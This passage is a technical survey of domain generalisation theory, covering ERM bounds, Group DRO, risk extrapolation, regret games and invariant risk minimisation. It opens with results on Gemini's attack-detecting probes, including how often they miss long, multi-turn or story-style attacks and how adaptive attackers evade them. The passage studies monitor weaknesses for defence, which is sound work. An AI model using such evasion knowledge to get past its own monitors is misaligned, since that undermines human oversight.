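Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues chose rolling attention for further experiments after comparing the test results, so its scores may be slightly too high. They also constructed the long prompts themselves, and real attackers may write different ones.

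A single overall score can hide the failure on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The attention probe had a weighted error of 3.5% and rolling attention had 2.6%, although the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and rolling attention missed 3%.

The probe remained unreliable under other shifts even after the length problem was solved. The rolling-attention probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, which were absent from its training data. Sending the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to a full language model gave a lower error than using either alone, but the margins of uncertainty were wide.

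These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier. An attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it gets through, whereas a new hospital does not choose its patients to defeat a pneumonia classifier. Error rates measured on a fixed set of new prompts may therefore underestimate how often the classifier fails against such attackers.

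## What can empirical risk minimisation guarantee on mixtures of the training environments, and beyond them?

Some theorems about ERM assume that environments are drawn at random, as new hospitals might be, and bound the average risk. Others assume that an opponent, such as an attacker who rewrites prompts, picks the worst environment from a permitted set.

### Environments drawn at random

The random model goes back to *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011), which treats each environment's distribution $P$ as a draw from a larger population $\mu$ of distributions. In its main example, a machine measures the properties of single blood cells, and a classifier has to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Each patient is an environment, and a laboratory's past and future patients come from the same population.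 The aim is a low average risk over that population,

$$\bar R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,[R_P(f)].$$

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, proved a bound that applies to pooled training as a special case. Let $\hat R_N(f)$ be the training loss averaged over $N$ environments, each with equal weight, and let $C$ be an upper limit on the loss of any predictor under consideration. For a standard family of predictors called kernel methods, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the family satisfies

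$$|\hat R_N(f)-\bar R(f)|\le C\,\frac{2+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}.$$

ERM picks the predictor with the lowest training loss $\hat R_N$. The average risk of this predictor exceeds its training loss by at most the right-hand side. For the predictor in the family with the lowest average risk, the training loss exceeds the average risk by at most the same amount. The average risk of ERM's predictor is therefore at most twice the right-hand side above the lowest in the family.

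The bound does not depend on the number of examples per environment. One slide from each of 1,000 hospitals gives an unbiased estimate of the average over hospitals, and the error shrinks as the number of hospitals $N$ grows, even if each hospital supplies only a few slides. The precision of a test score depends on the number of environments in the same way.

For small $N$, the bound is too loose to use. If $C = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the excess is at most $14.9/\sqrt N$. With five hospitals this is 6.7, although no loss can exceed 2. The bound drops below 2 at 56 hospitals and reaches 0.1 at about 22,000. ERM will usually do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The useful part is the rate, since four times as many environments halve the bound.

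The comparison is also only with the best single predictor, which may itself perform badly. Blanchard and colleagues built an artificial task in which the points of each environment lie on an ellipse. The long axis determines the labels, and its direction varies at random over 90 degrees from one environment to the next. With 16, 64 or 256 environments, pooled training did no better than guessing, however many examples each environment supplied. Presumably no single classifier in the family does much better, in which case more environments cannot help.

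A classifier that also receives a batch of unlabelled points from the new environment can use them to estimate the ellipse's orientation. Blanchard and colleagues call this marginal transfer learning. On the artificial task, it clearly outperformed pooling and improved as the number of environments grew. It made little difference on the blood cells, where, after training on ten patients, the pooled classifier mislabelled 2.32% of the cells from 25 new patients, compared with 2.29% for the version with unlabelled batches.

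Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, showed that such a batch can help only if the relation between input and label differs between environments and the batch contains information about the environment that the single input does not. If the edge of a brain scan already shows which brand of scanner produced it, a batch of other scans from that scanner adds nothing. Under pure covariate shift the relation is the same everywhere, so knowing the environment cannot improve a classifier that has learned the relation correctly, though it might still help a linear model of a curved relation. The two conditions are sufficient if the batch identifies the environment completely, but not in general. When a new environment is very unlike the training ones, this method has to extrapolate like any other, so Müller and colleagues suggest measuring how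 far the batch lies from the training environments to alert users when this happens.

### The worst mixture is a single training environment

Now suppose that an opponent sees the finished classifier and then chooses any mixture of the training environments to test it on. Because the mixture's risk is a weighted average of the environments' risks, it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the opponent gains nothing from mixing:

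$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge 0,\ \sum\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=\max_eR_e(f).$$

If a classifier errs on 5%, 10% and 20% of cases at three hospitals, its error on any mixture of them is at most 20%. An opponent who chooses the mixture can reach that maximum by using only the third hospital.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) chooses the classifier that minimises this maximum. It gives the best possible guarantee over mixtures if the training losses are close to the true risks. ERM has a weaker guarantee. If losses cannot be negative and $E$ environments count equally, the worst risk is at most $E$ times the average. For example, if the average error over five hospitals is 2%, no mixture of them has an error above 10%.

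The same inequality explains why ERM and Group DRO can be hard to tell apart with large neural networks. A network that fits every training example has zero loss in every training environment, which is the minimum for both methods, so the largest training loss no longer identifies the environment where the network will fail on new examples. Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, keeps the training losses nearer to the true risks. A 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues examined this case. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite it as finding that Group DRO gave no better solutions than strongly regularised ERM, while *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites it as finding a large gain from Group DRO on rare groups. It is unclear from these summaries how much Group DRO adds once both methods have suitable regularisation.

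### Two risks and one parameter

An example with one parameter $b$ shows what happens inside and outside the mixtures. The task is to predict a number with squared error, and the model always predicts $b$. In environment A the correct answer is always 0, so the risk is $b^2$. In environment B it is always 1, so the risk is $(b-1)^2$. Put weight $\lambda$ on B and $1-\lambda$ on A. The combined risk is

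$$(1-\lambda)b^2+\lambda(b-1)^2=(b-\lambda)^2+\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

The best choice is $b=\lambda$, which leaves a risk of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and any other $b$ has an excess risk of $(b-\lambda)^2$.

With equal amounts of data from A and B, ERM picks $b=0.5$. On mixtures, $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the excess is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the test data come from A or B alone. This choice of $b$ minimises the worst-case excess on mixtures, so Group DRO would also pick it. But if 90% of the data came from A, ERM would pick 0.1 and have an excess of 0.81 in B, whereas Group DRO would still pick 0.5.

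If A has a weight of −0.5 and B a weight of 1.5, the best $b$ is 1.5, and the excess of ERM rises to $(0.5-1.5)^2=1$. But the minimum "risk" is then $1.5\times(-0.5)=-0.75$, and no real distribution can have a negative average squared error. These weights would require the answer to be 0 with a probability of −50%. The risk at $b=0.5$ is 0.25 for every $\lambda$, because A and B have equal risks there. The excess therefore rises only because ERM is compared with an impossible optimum.

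The same weights can describe a real environment if the training environments are less extreme. Suppose 40% of the answers in A and 60% of those in B are 1. Weights of −0.5 on A and 1.5 on B then describe an environment in which 70% of the answers are 1. ERM still predicts 0.5, but the best prediction is 0.7, so the excess is 0.04, compared with at most 0.01 on mixtures.

### Training against extrapolated risks

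*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* turns negative weights into a training method. As in Group DRO, an opponent chooses the weights after seeing the classifier, but each weight may now go down to $-\alpha$. The opponent's best move is to give every environment except the worst one the minimum weight. With $E$ environments, the worst one receives $1+(E-1)\alpha$, and the method minimises

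$$(1+E\alpha)\max_eR_e(f)-\alpha\sum_eR_e(f).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives Group DRO. A larger $\alpha$ penalises differences between the environments' risks more heavily, and in the limit the risks are forced to be equal. The method can therefore make a classifier worse in the environments where it was doing well.

Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, shows why someone might want this. A rule that uses only colour errs on 10% and 20% of the images in the two training environments, while a rule that uses only shape errs on 25% in both. Group DRO compares 20% with 25% and chooses colour, correctly, because on every mixture colour is right at least 80% of the time. With negative weights, the score of the colour rule is

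$$(1+2\alpha)\times0.20-\alpha\times0.30=0.20+0.10\,\alpha,$$

while that of the shape rule stays at 0.25. The method switches to shape as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, long before it reaches the value of 7 that would describe the actual test environment.

Networks trained in these ways behaved as predicted in the test environment, where colour misleads. Group DRO was 22.3% accurate, and the method with negative weights was 66.1% accurate. A simpler version, which penalises the variance of the environments' risks, reached 68.7%. Some of these results relied on settings tuned on the test environment. In DomainBed, when settings were tuned only on the training environments, the variance version did no better than ERM on this dataset.

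Equal risks are the wrong goal when some environments are harder than others. Suppose pathologists mislabel 10% of the slides at one hospital and none at another. A perfect classifier then has measured errors of 10% and 0%, and with $\alpha=1$ its score is $3\times0.10-0.10=0.20$. A classifier with a measured error of 15% at both hospitals scores 0.15, so the method selects it even though its error is higher at both.

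The same value of $\alpha$ can also produce a possible shift in one feature and an impossible shift in another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* considers four environments with two independent yes-or-no features. The first feature is present in 40% or 60% of examples and the second in 10% or 90%, with one environment for each combination. With $\alpha=0.5$, the opponent can give the environment with rates of 60% and 90% a weight of 2.5 and each of the others −0.5. The first feature is then present in 80% of examples and the second in 170%, which is impossible.

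### A game with many rounds

In the one-shot version with mixtures, the opponent always picks a single training environment. With bounded negative weights, the opponent picks a single environment to receive the largest weight and gives every other one the minimum. Either way there are only $E$ moves to consider, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this hides any difference in difficulty between interpolation and extrapolation. They therefore study a game with $T$ rounds. Both sides know the $E$ environments and their risk functions from the start. In round $t$:

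1. The player chooses parameters $\beta_t$.
2. The opponent chooses weights $\lambda_t$ from the permitted set.
3. The weights define a risk function $f_t(\beta)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(\beta)$, and the player suffers the loss $f_t(\beta_t)$.
4. The player sees $f_t$ and may choose new parameters for the next round.

After the last round, the player's regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters, chosen with knowledge of every round:

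$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\beta).$$

If only the total loss counted, an opponent could force the same loss in every round, and the game would be $T$ copies of the one-shot version. Regret instead compares the player's total loss with that of someone who faces the same sequence but has to use one predictor throughout. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round tends to zero.

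Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each environment's risk is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so has a single minimum.

The two risks above give a simple example. In the table, the player starts at $b=0.5$ and then always picks the $b$ with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. The opponent alternates between B and A.

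| Round | Player's $b$ | Environment | Loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | A | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | B | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.67 | A | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The second round adds a lot of regret because the player has seen only B and has moved to 1. Later rounds move $b$ less and less. If the pattern continues, regret is about 1.78 after 100 rounds and 2.35 after 1,000. It grows like a quarter of the natural logarithm of $T$, and average regret per round falls from 0.018 to 0.0024.

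The player's strategy, follow-the-leader, minimises the sum of the risks met so far. Dividing that sum by the number of rounds gives the average loss on the pooled environments, so follow-the-leader is ERM, retrained after every round with equal weight on each round's environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Hazan and colleagues that bounds the strategy's regret by a constant times $\log T$ against any sequence of strongly convex losses.

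An opponent restricted to mixtures of known environments is much weaker than one who can use any strongly convex loss, so some cleverer method might have been expected to do better. The first theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues rules this out. If both sides play as well as possible, the regret $V_T$ satisfies

$$V_T>\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the environments' risks, and $g$ is the steepest slope that the opponent can guarantee whatever point the player chooses. In the example, $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are both 2 and $g$ is 1, so the bound is $(\log T)/32$.

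The proof shows that the opponent can add regret of order $1/t$ in each round $t$. Let $\beta^*$ be the best fixed choice for the earlier rounds. If the player is some distance from $\beta^*$, the opponent repeats the average of all the earlier mixtures. This average is itself a mixture, and $\beta^*$ is optimal for it, so the player's distance from $\beta^*$ adds regret. If the player is close to $\beta^*$, the opponent picks a mixture whose risk slopes steeply at that point. The best fixed choice in hindsight then shifts slightly downhill, and the player incurs regret for not having made that shift. In both cases the regret grows by at least $g^2\sigma_{\min}/(16\sigma_{\max}^2t)$, so the total over $T$ rounds grows at least logarithmically, because $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T$ is larger than $\log T$.

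The lower bound depends on how much the environments disagree, not on how many there are. If the correct answer in B were 0.1 instead of 1, $g$ would fall to 0.1 and the bound would be a hundred times smaller. If one set of parameters were optimal in every environment, $g$ would be zero and the theorem would give no lower bound.

### When the opponent may use negative weights

Suppose the weights may go down to $-\alpha$, and the opponent still sees the player's choice before responding. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. With $\alpha=1$, their proof uses the risks $b^2$ and $b^4+\tfrac12b^2$. If the player picks a $b$ of size 1 or more, the opponent plays $b^2$, and the player loses at least 1. If the player picks a smaller $b$, the opponent doubles the first risk and subtracts the second, which gives

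$$2b^2-\left(b^4+\tfrac12b^2\right)=\tfrac32b^2-b^4.$$

This loss is zero or more for a small $b$, but it is −10 at $b=2$. If the opponent uses this second response in more than half of the rounds, always playing 2 would have given a large negative total loss, while the player's total loss is at least zero. Otherwise, the player has lost at least 1 in at least half of the rounds, and always playing 0 would have given a total loss of zero. In both cases the regret is at least $T/2$.

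Subtracting one bowl-shaped function from another can leave a function that is not bowl-shaped, which makes extrapolation harder than interpolation. But the proof relies on a loss of −10. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that real data with squared error can produce the two risks, but no real data can produce their combination, because squared error is never negative. The theorem therefore does not show that real distributions beyond the mixtures are this hard.

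The other two theorems weaken the opponent, who now has to fix the whole sequence before the first round. This removes the need to respond to each choice, but the computation remains difficult. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping regret below linear growth is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof starts from a network of connected points and the problem of finding the largest set of points with no direct connection between them. If that set has $\gamma$ members, a classical result states that

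$$\frac1\gamma=\min_\beta\ \beta^{\top}(I+A)\beta,$$

where the entries of $\beta$ are non-negative and sum to one, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A$ records which points are connected. For three points in a row, the two end points form the largest set. Giving each of them a weight of one half makes the expression equal to one half, as it should be.

This expression need not be convex, but it equals a combination of two strongly convex risks, one with a negative weight. The opponent plays it in every round. A player with slowly growing regret would eventually have an average loss of at most $2/\gamma$. The player would then have found the size of the largest set to within a factor of two, which is itself NP-hard. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this an exponential gap between interpolation and extrapolation, though NP-hardness shows only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals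 NP.

Their last theorem shows that, even with unlimited computing time, regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ against an opponent who fixes the sequence in advance. This is because a negative weight can cancel the curvature of a strongly convex risk and leave an ordinary convex loss, such as the absolute error. For example, over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, any player is wrong about 5,000 times on average. If one adviser always predicts heads and another always predicts tails, the luckier of the two makes about 40 fewer mistakes on average. That advantage grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and no player can obtain it without knowing the tosses beforehand.

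Plain ERM does not achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in general. Suppose $b$ lies between −1 and 1, the first loss is $0.5b$, and the later losses alternate between $-b$ and $b$. Negative weights can produce these linear losses by cancelling the curvature. After the first round the running total is $0.5b$, so ERM picks −1 and loses 1. The total is then $-0.5b$, so ERM picks 1 and loses 1 again. This repeats in every later round, although always playing 0 would give zero loss.

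The player can fix this by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the running total before minimising it. In this example, enough noise outweighs the small swings in the total, so the choice no longer depends on the last round and the gains and losses roughly cancel. This noisy ERM is called follow-the-perturbed-leader. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, Suggala and Netrapalli showed in 2020 that it attains the $\sqrt T$ rate if the player has a routine that approximately minimises non-convex functions. The hardness result means such a routine cannot be fast in general.

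| Permitted weights | Opponent | Growth of the lowest regret anyone can guarantee | Method that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | Responds to each choice | $\log T$ | ERM |
| Down to $-\alpha$ | Responds to each choice | $T$ | No method avoids linear growth |
| Down to $-\alpha$ | Fixes the sequence in advance | $\sqrt T$ | Noisy ERM, given a routine for non-convex minimisation |

Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 in the first row and 0.01 in the last. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that extrapolation is much harder to compute but does not need vastly more data. They also interpret the noise as theoretical support for regularisation, and so for the findings of Sagawa and colleagues. The link is loose, because using random noise against an opponent's sequence differs from limiting how closely a network fits its training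 data.

### What "optimal" means here

ERM is optimal in the first row in that no other method can guarantee slower growth of regret against the worst sequence. Its error can still be large. On mixtures in the two-risk example, ERM has a risk of 0.25 in an environment where another choice would have zero risk, and the theorem does not guarantee that the best fixed predictor performs well. The optimality also applies only to the growth rate, not to the constant factor, so another method's regret could be several times smaller for every $T$.

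Another method may also do better than ERM on the sequences that occur. The theorem gives no reason to expect ERM to outperform it on any particular sequence, and the worst sequence may never arise. If environments arrive at random from a fixed population, slowly growing regret implies that the average loss approaches that of the best single predictor for the population, which is also the target in Blanchard and colleagues' theorem.

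Regret also assumes that the player sees each round's risk function before the next round, which in practice requires labelled data from every new environment. Suppose ERM trains on the two usual Colored MNIST environments and is then tested on the reversed one in each later round, with all rounds weighted equally. It starts by using colour and is 10% accurate. After one labelled round, colour predicts the label correctly on only 60% of the pooled data, so ERM switches to shape and is 75% accurate. After nine, it uses colour again, with the association reversed, and is 90% accurate. Its average regret will become small, but a hospital that installs a classifier once and never sends back labels keeps using the first-round classifier.

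The first theorem and the $\log T$ guarantee for ERM also need strongly convex risks. Squared error with a linear model meets this condition if the inputs vary in every direction, and a penalty on large parameters can make other convex risks strongly convex. The risk of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the linear theory may not fully carry over.

Negative weights are only one way to describe conditions beyond the training environments. Other theories allow every distribution within a set distance of the training data, or every change that leaves the causes of the label intact. The training data don't determine the right $\alpha$, and in the two-risk example the worst excess risk of ERM grows as $(0.5+\alpha)^2$. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that reweighting suits changes in the proportions of known groups better than new environments. A stain that none of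 the training hospitals used has probability zero in each of them, and therefore in every weighted sum of them, even if some weights are negative.

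## Do results proved for linear models hold for nonlinear ones?

The proof that ERM is optimal on mixtures needs convex losses, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. Theory about avoiding shortcuts has a similar limit. Its best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features that are invariant across the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM works with linear models once there are enough training environments. It also proves that a nonlinear classifier can look invariant in all the training environments and still rely on a shortcut in a new one.

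### The model and the IRM objective

Both theorems use the same model of the data. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. The label determines the centres of two groups of features, and a function $f$ combines the features into the input $x$:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

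Here $z_c$ contains $d_c$ invariant features and $z_e$ contains $d_e$ environmental ones. The centre $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and the spread $\sigma_e$ can change. The function $f$ maps the features to the input $x$, as a camera turns an animal and a hillside into pixels. The classifier receives only $x$, but no two sets of features produce the same $x$, so the classifier could in principle recover the features.

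The target is the best classifier that uses only the invariant features. For that classifier, the log-odds that the label is $+1$ are

$$\frac{2\mu_c\cdot z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

It is less accurate in the training environments than a classifier that also uses $z_e$, but its accuracy is the same everywhere.

To find it, IRM divides the classifier into a featuriser $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a linear last layer with coefficients $\beta$. It minimises the average risk over $E$ training environments, subject to a constraint:

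$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_eR_e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_bR_e(\Phi,b)\ \text{ for every }e.$$

The constraint requires that one set of coefficients be best in every training environment. If a hillside predicts "coyote" strongly at one camera and weakly at another, its best coefficient differs, so a featuriser that includes the hillside in its output should violate the constraint. In practice, developers replace the constraint with a penalty on the slope of each environment's risk with respect to $\beta$, since the slope is zero at the best coefficients.

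### The linear theorem in two dimensions

If $f$ and $\Phi$ are both linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the solution of IRM is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E>d_e$. The training environments have to outnumber the environmental dimensions. (The theorem excludes some special arrangements of centres and spreads, which have probability zero if these come from a continuous distribution.)

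Let $p$ be a unit vector in the space of environmental features. The best coefficient for the single feature $p\cdot z_e$ is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, and the direction $p$ looks invariant if this coefficient is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ components to adjust. If there are at most $d_e$ environments and their centres $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some direction satisfies all the equations.

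In one example, two environmental features each have a spread of 1, and two training environments have centres $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both centres project to about 0.71 along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so the best coefficient is 1.41 in both environments. There is also one invariant feature with centre 0.5 and spread 1, and the two labels are equally common. The table compares the classifier that IRM chooses in this case with the optimal invariant predictor.

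| Centre of the environment | Best coefficient along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | Accuracy of IRM's classifier | Accuracy of the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, training | 1.41 | 80.7% | 69.1% |
| $(0,1)$, training | 1.41 | 80.7% | 69.1% |
| $(1,1)$, new | 2.83 | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| $(-1,-1)$, new | −2.83 | 19.3% | 69.1% |

In the last environment, the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses, and IRM's classifier is wrong four times out of five. ERM would produce the same classifier. By symmetry, the best linear classifier on the pooled data uses the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with a coefficient of 1.41, which already satisfies IRM's constraint. Penalising differences between the environments' risks would not help either, because both training risks are equal.

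Now move the environment at $(1,1)$ into the training data. IRM rejects the classifier, even though it is 92.6% accurate there, because a coefficient of 2.83 would fit that environment better. No other direction survives. A direction $(a,b)$ has projected centres $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in the three environments, and these are equal only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. IRM therefore has to use the invariant feature alone. (Equal spreads are one of the excluded arrangements, but the direct check shows that the conclusion holds here.)

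Rosenfeld and colleagues also simulated a case with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and, as long as nothing changed, 99.8% using the environmental ones. With fewer than six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM and failed just as badly when they reversed the environmental features. With more than six, and in some runs with exactly six, it did much better than ERM under the reversal. However, training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty strength and learning rate.

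The original IRM paper proved only that a larger number of environments is sufficient. The new result also covers datasets with fewer environments than the threshold, which probably include most real ones. With five training hospitals, the theorem guarantees success only if the hospitals differ in at most four dimensions. Nobody knows how many dimensions tissue slides differ in, but staining, scanner optics, compression and the mix of patients could easily account for more than four.

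### A nonlinear classifier that no seen-environment test could expose

Counting equations doesn't work for nonlinear models because a nonlinear featuriser can behave differently in different regions of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a classifier whose behaviour changes between regions in a way that can't be detected from the training data.

1. Draw a ball around the centre of the environmental features for each label in each training environment, with a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon\,d_e}$ when the spread is 1. The number $\epsilon$ can be anything above 1.
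2. If an example's environmental features fall inside one of the balls, pass on only the invariant features. The classifier then agrees exactly with the optimal invariant predictor.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, pass on all the features. The classifier then agrees exactly with ERM.

In high dimensions, nearly all training examples fall inside the balls. With 1,000 environmental dimensions, an example typically lies about $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ from its centre, and it rarely strays far from that distance. With $\epsilon=1.5$ the radius is 38.7. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

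$$p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)=e^{-31.25}\approx2.7\times10^{-14},$$

or about 3 examples in $10^{14}$. In a seen-environment test set of a billion examples, the chance of even one such example is below 1 in 37,000. Finding it would not count against the classifier anyway, because ERM's predictions are on average more accurate than the invariant ones in the training environments. No feasible seen-environment test set could therefore expose the switch. IRM's penalty hardly registers it either, since the penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$.

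A new environment can fall almost entirely outside the balls. Suppose its centre is 30 units from the centre of every ball. The squared distance from a new example to any of those centres then averages $30^2+1000=1900$ and rarely differs from that by more than 200. The squared radius is 1500, so the classifier behaves like ERM on practically every example. The published theorem requires a larger distance, but 30 units is enough here. If the environmental features also reverse strongly enough, and ERM's coefficients worked reasonably well in each training environment, the theorem implies an error rate above about 97%.

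An unseen-environment test set could reveal this failure, but, as with any shortcut, only if the environmental features change enough to mislead the classifier.

### Would training find such a classifier?

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in the nonlinear case, IRM and its variants do not fundamentally improve on ERM, but this is stronger than their proof supports. They prove that a bad classifier can nearly satisfy the objective, but they don't show that training a network would produce it. In ordinary machine learning, there is also, for almost any training set, a large network that fits every example and is wrong nearly everywhere else. Trained networks still often generalise well, so the existence of a bad solution is weak evidence that training will reach it.

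Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) object in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featuriser memorise where each one lies. In Colored MNIST, the training and test environments share the same support, so there is no separate region where the featuriser could switch to behaving differently. Kamath and colleagues cite work by Ahuja and others arguing that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

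The theorem still shows that a guarantee for nonlinear models needs a further assumption, such as overlap, a restricted set of functions, or a property of the training algorithm. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) takes the last approach. It analyzes the training of a two-layer convolutional network, a simple image network, and proves that ERM learns both invariant features and shortcuts. If ERM has learned a useful feature poorly, later training with the usual form of IRM can hardly learn it. In that analysis, the failure comes from features the network never learned properly, not from a hidden switch.

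Experiments with trained networks do not show which explanation matters more. IRM did no better than ERM in DomainBed when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it without using data from the test environment. Instability, poor tuning or too few environments could each have caused that result.

### The gap between IRM and the form that developers use

Yet another explanation is that the usual objective does not enforce invariance. In the original definition, the function on top of the featuriser can be anything. The average label for each value of the featuriser's output then has to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. The form that developers use allows only a linear function on top. Kamath and colleagues show that for squared error this asks much less. Writing $\varphi(X)$ for the classifier's score, the condition is only that

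$$\mathbb E_e\big[\varphi(X)\,(\varphi(X)-Y)\big]=0\quad\text{for every training environment }e,$$

which means that multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot reduce the loss in any of them.

The experiment testing this difference used a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. The first two columns of numbers are scores in favour of the label that the shape suggests.

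| Method | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they disagree | Loss in the training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original definition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear form | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on colour even more than ERM does, which is possible because two errors cancel. When shape and colour disagree, the average label in the direction of the shape is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the classifier's score of 0.29 is too low in both. When they agree, the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, so its score of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. The two errors balance exactly within each environment, so rescaling the scores brings no improvement. The original definition excludes this classifier because the averages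 differ between environments.

Adding any number of training environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time does not help, because the linear form still selects the same classifier. This does not contradict the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the task does not fit their model and the featuriser here is nonlinear.

The practical harm in this example is limited because all three classifiers follow the shape, so they are 90% accurate in every environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images, the penalised form clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST and roughly matched it on a version with these new percentages. Its disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

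Full IRM also has problems. With finite data, no two environments give exactly the same averages, so often no useful classifier satisfies the constraint exactly. In one example, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most 0.5 percentage points to imitate sampling noise, and the linear form with an exact constraint returned a classifier whose score is always zero. Even with unlimited data, full IRM can choose badly between two invariant predictors. In another of their examples, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive.

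They also prove a positive result for nonlinear models. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the probabilities in each environment depend on some parameters through an analytic function, meaning that its values on a small range determine its values everywhere. Then almost any two training environments are enough for full IRM to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family of environments. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many environments from part of the range can be too few. A split that tests this assumption would order environments by a measured quantity, such as staining strength, and use part of the range for training and a distant part for testing.

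### New combinations and additive models

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, ask a question that does not depend on any training method. If two functions of a given kind agree on the training distribution $P$, do they have to agree on the test distribution $Q$ as well? With $D_P(f,g)$ for the average squared difference between the two functions over $P$, and $D_Q(f,g)$ for the average over $Q$, their measure is the largest possible ratio,

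$$\tau=\sup_{f,g}\ \frac{D_Q(f,g)}{D_P(f,g)}.$$

If one function is the truth and the other is the trained model, $\tau$ limits how much larger the squared error can be on $Q$ than on $P$. For linear functions, $\tau$ is small as long as $Q$ varies little in every direction in which $P$ varies little. For two-layer neural networks, there is generally no limit once $Q$ contains inputs outside the support of $P$, because two networks can agree perfectly on $P$ and differ greatly on $Q$.

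Additive models lie between these cases. They have the form $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, where each $f_i$ can be any curve but the inputs do not interact. Dong and Ma prove that such models extrapolate to new combinations of familiar values. For continuous inputs, they assume that each pair of inputs follows a normal distribution, that each input has the same distribution in training and test, and that the training inputs have a well-conditioned covariance, meaning that no input is close to a linear combination of the others.

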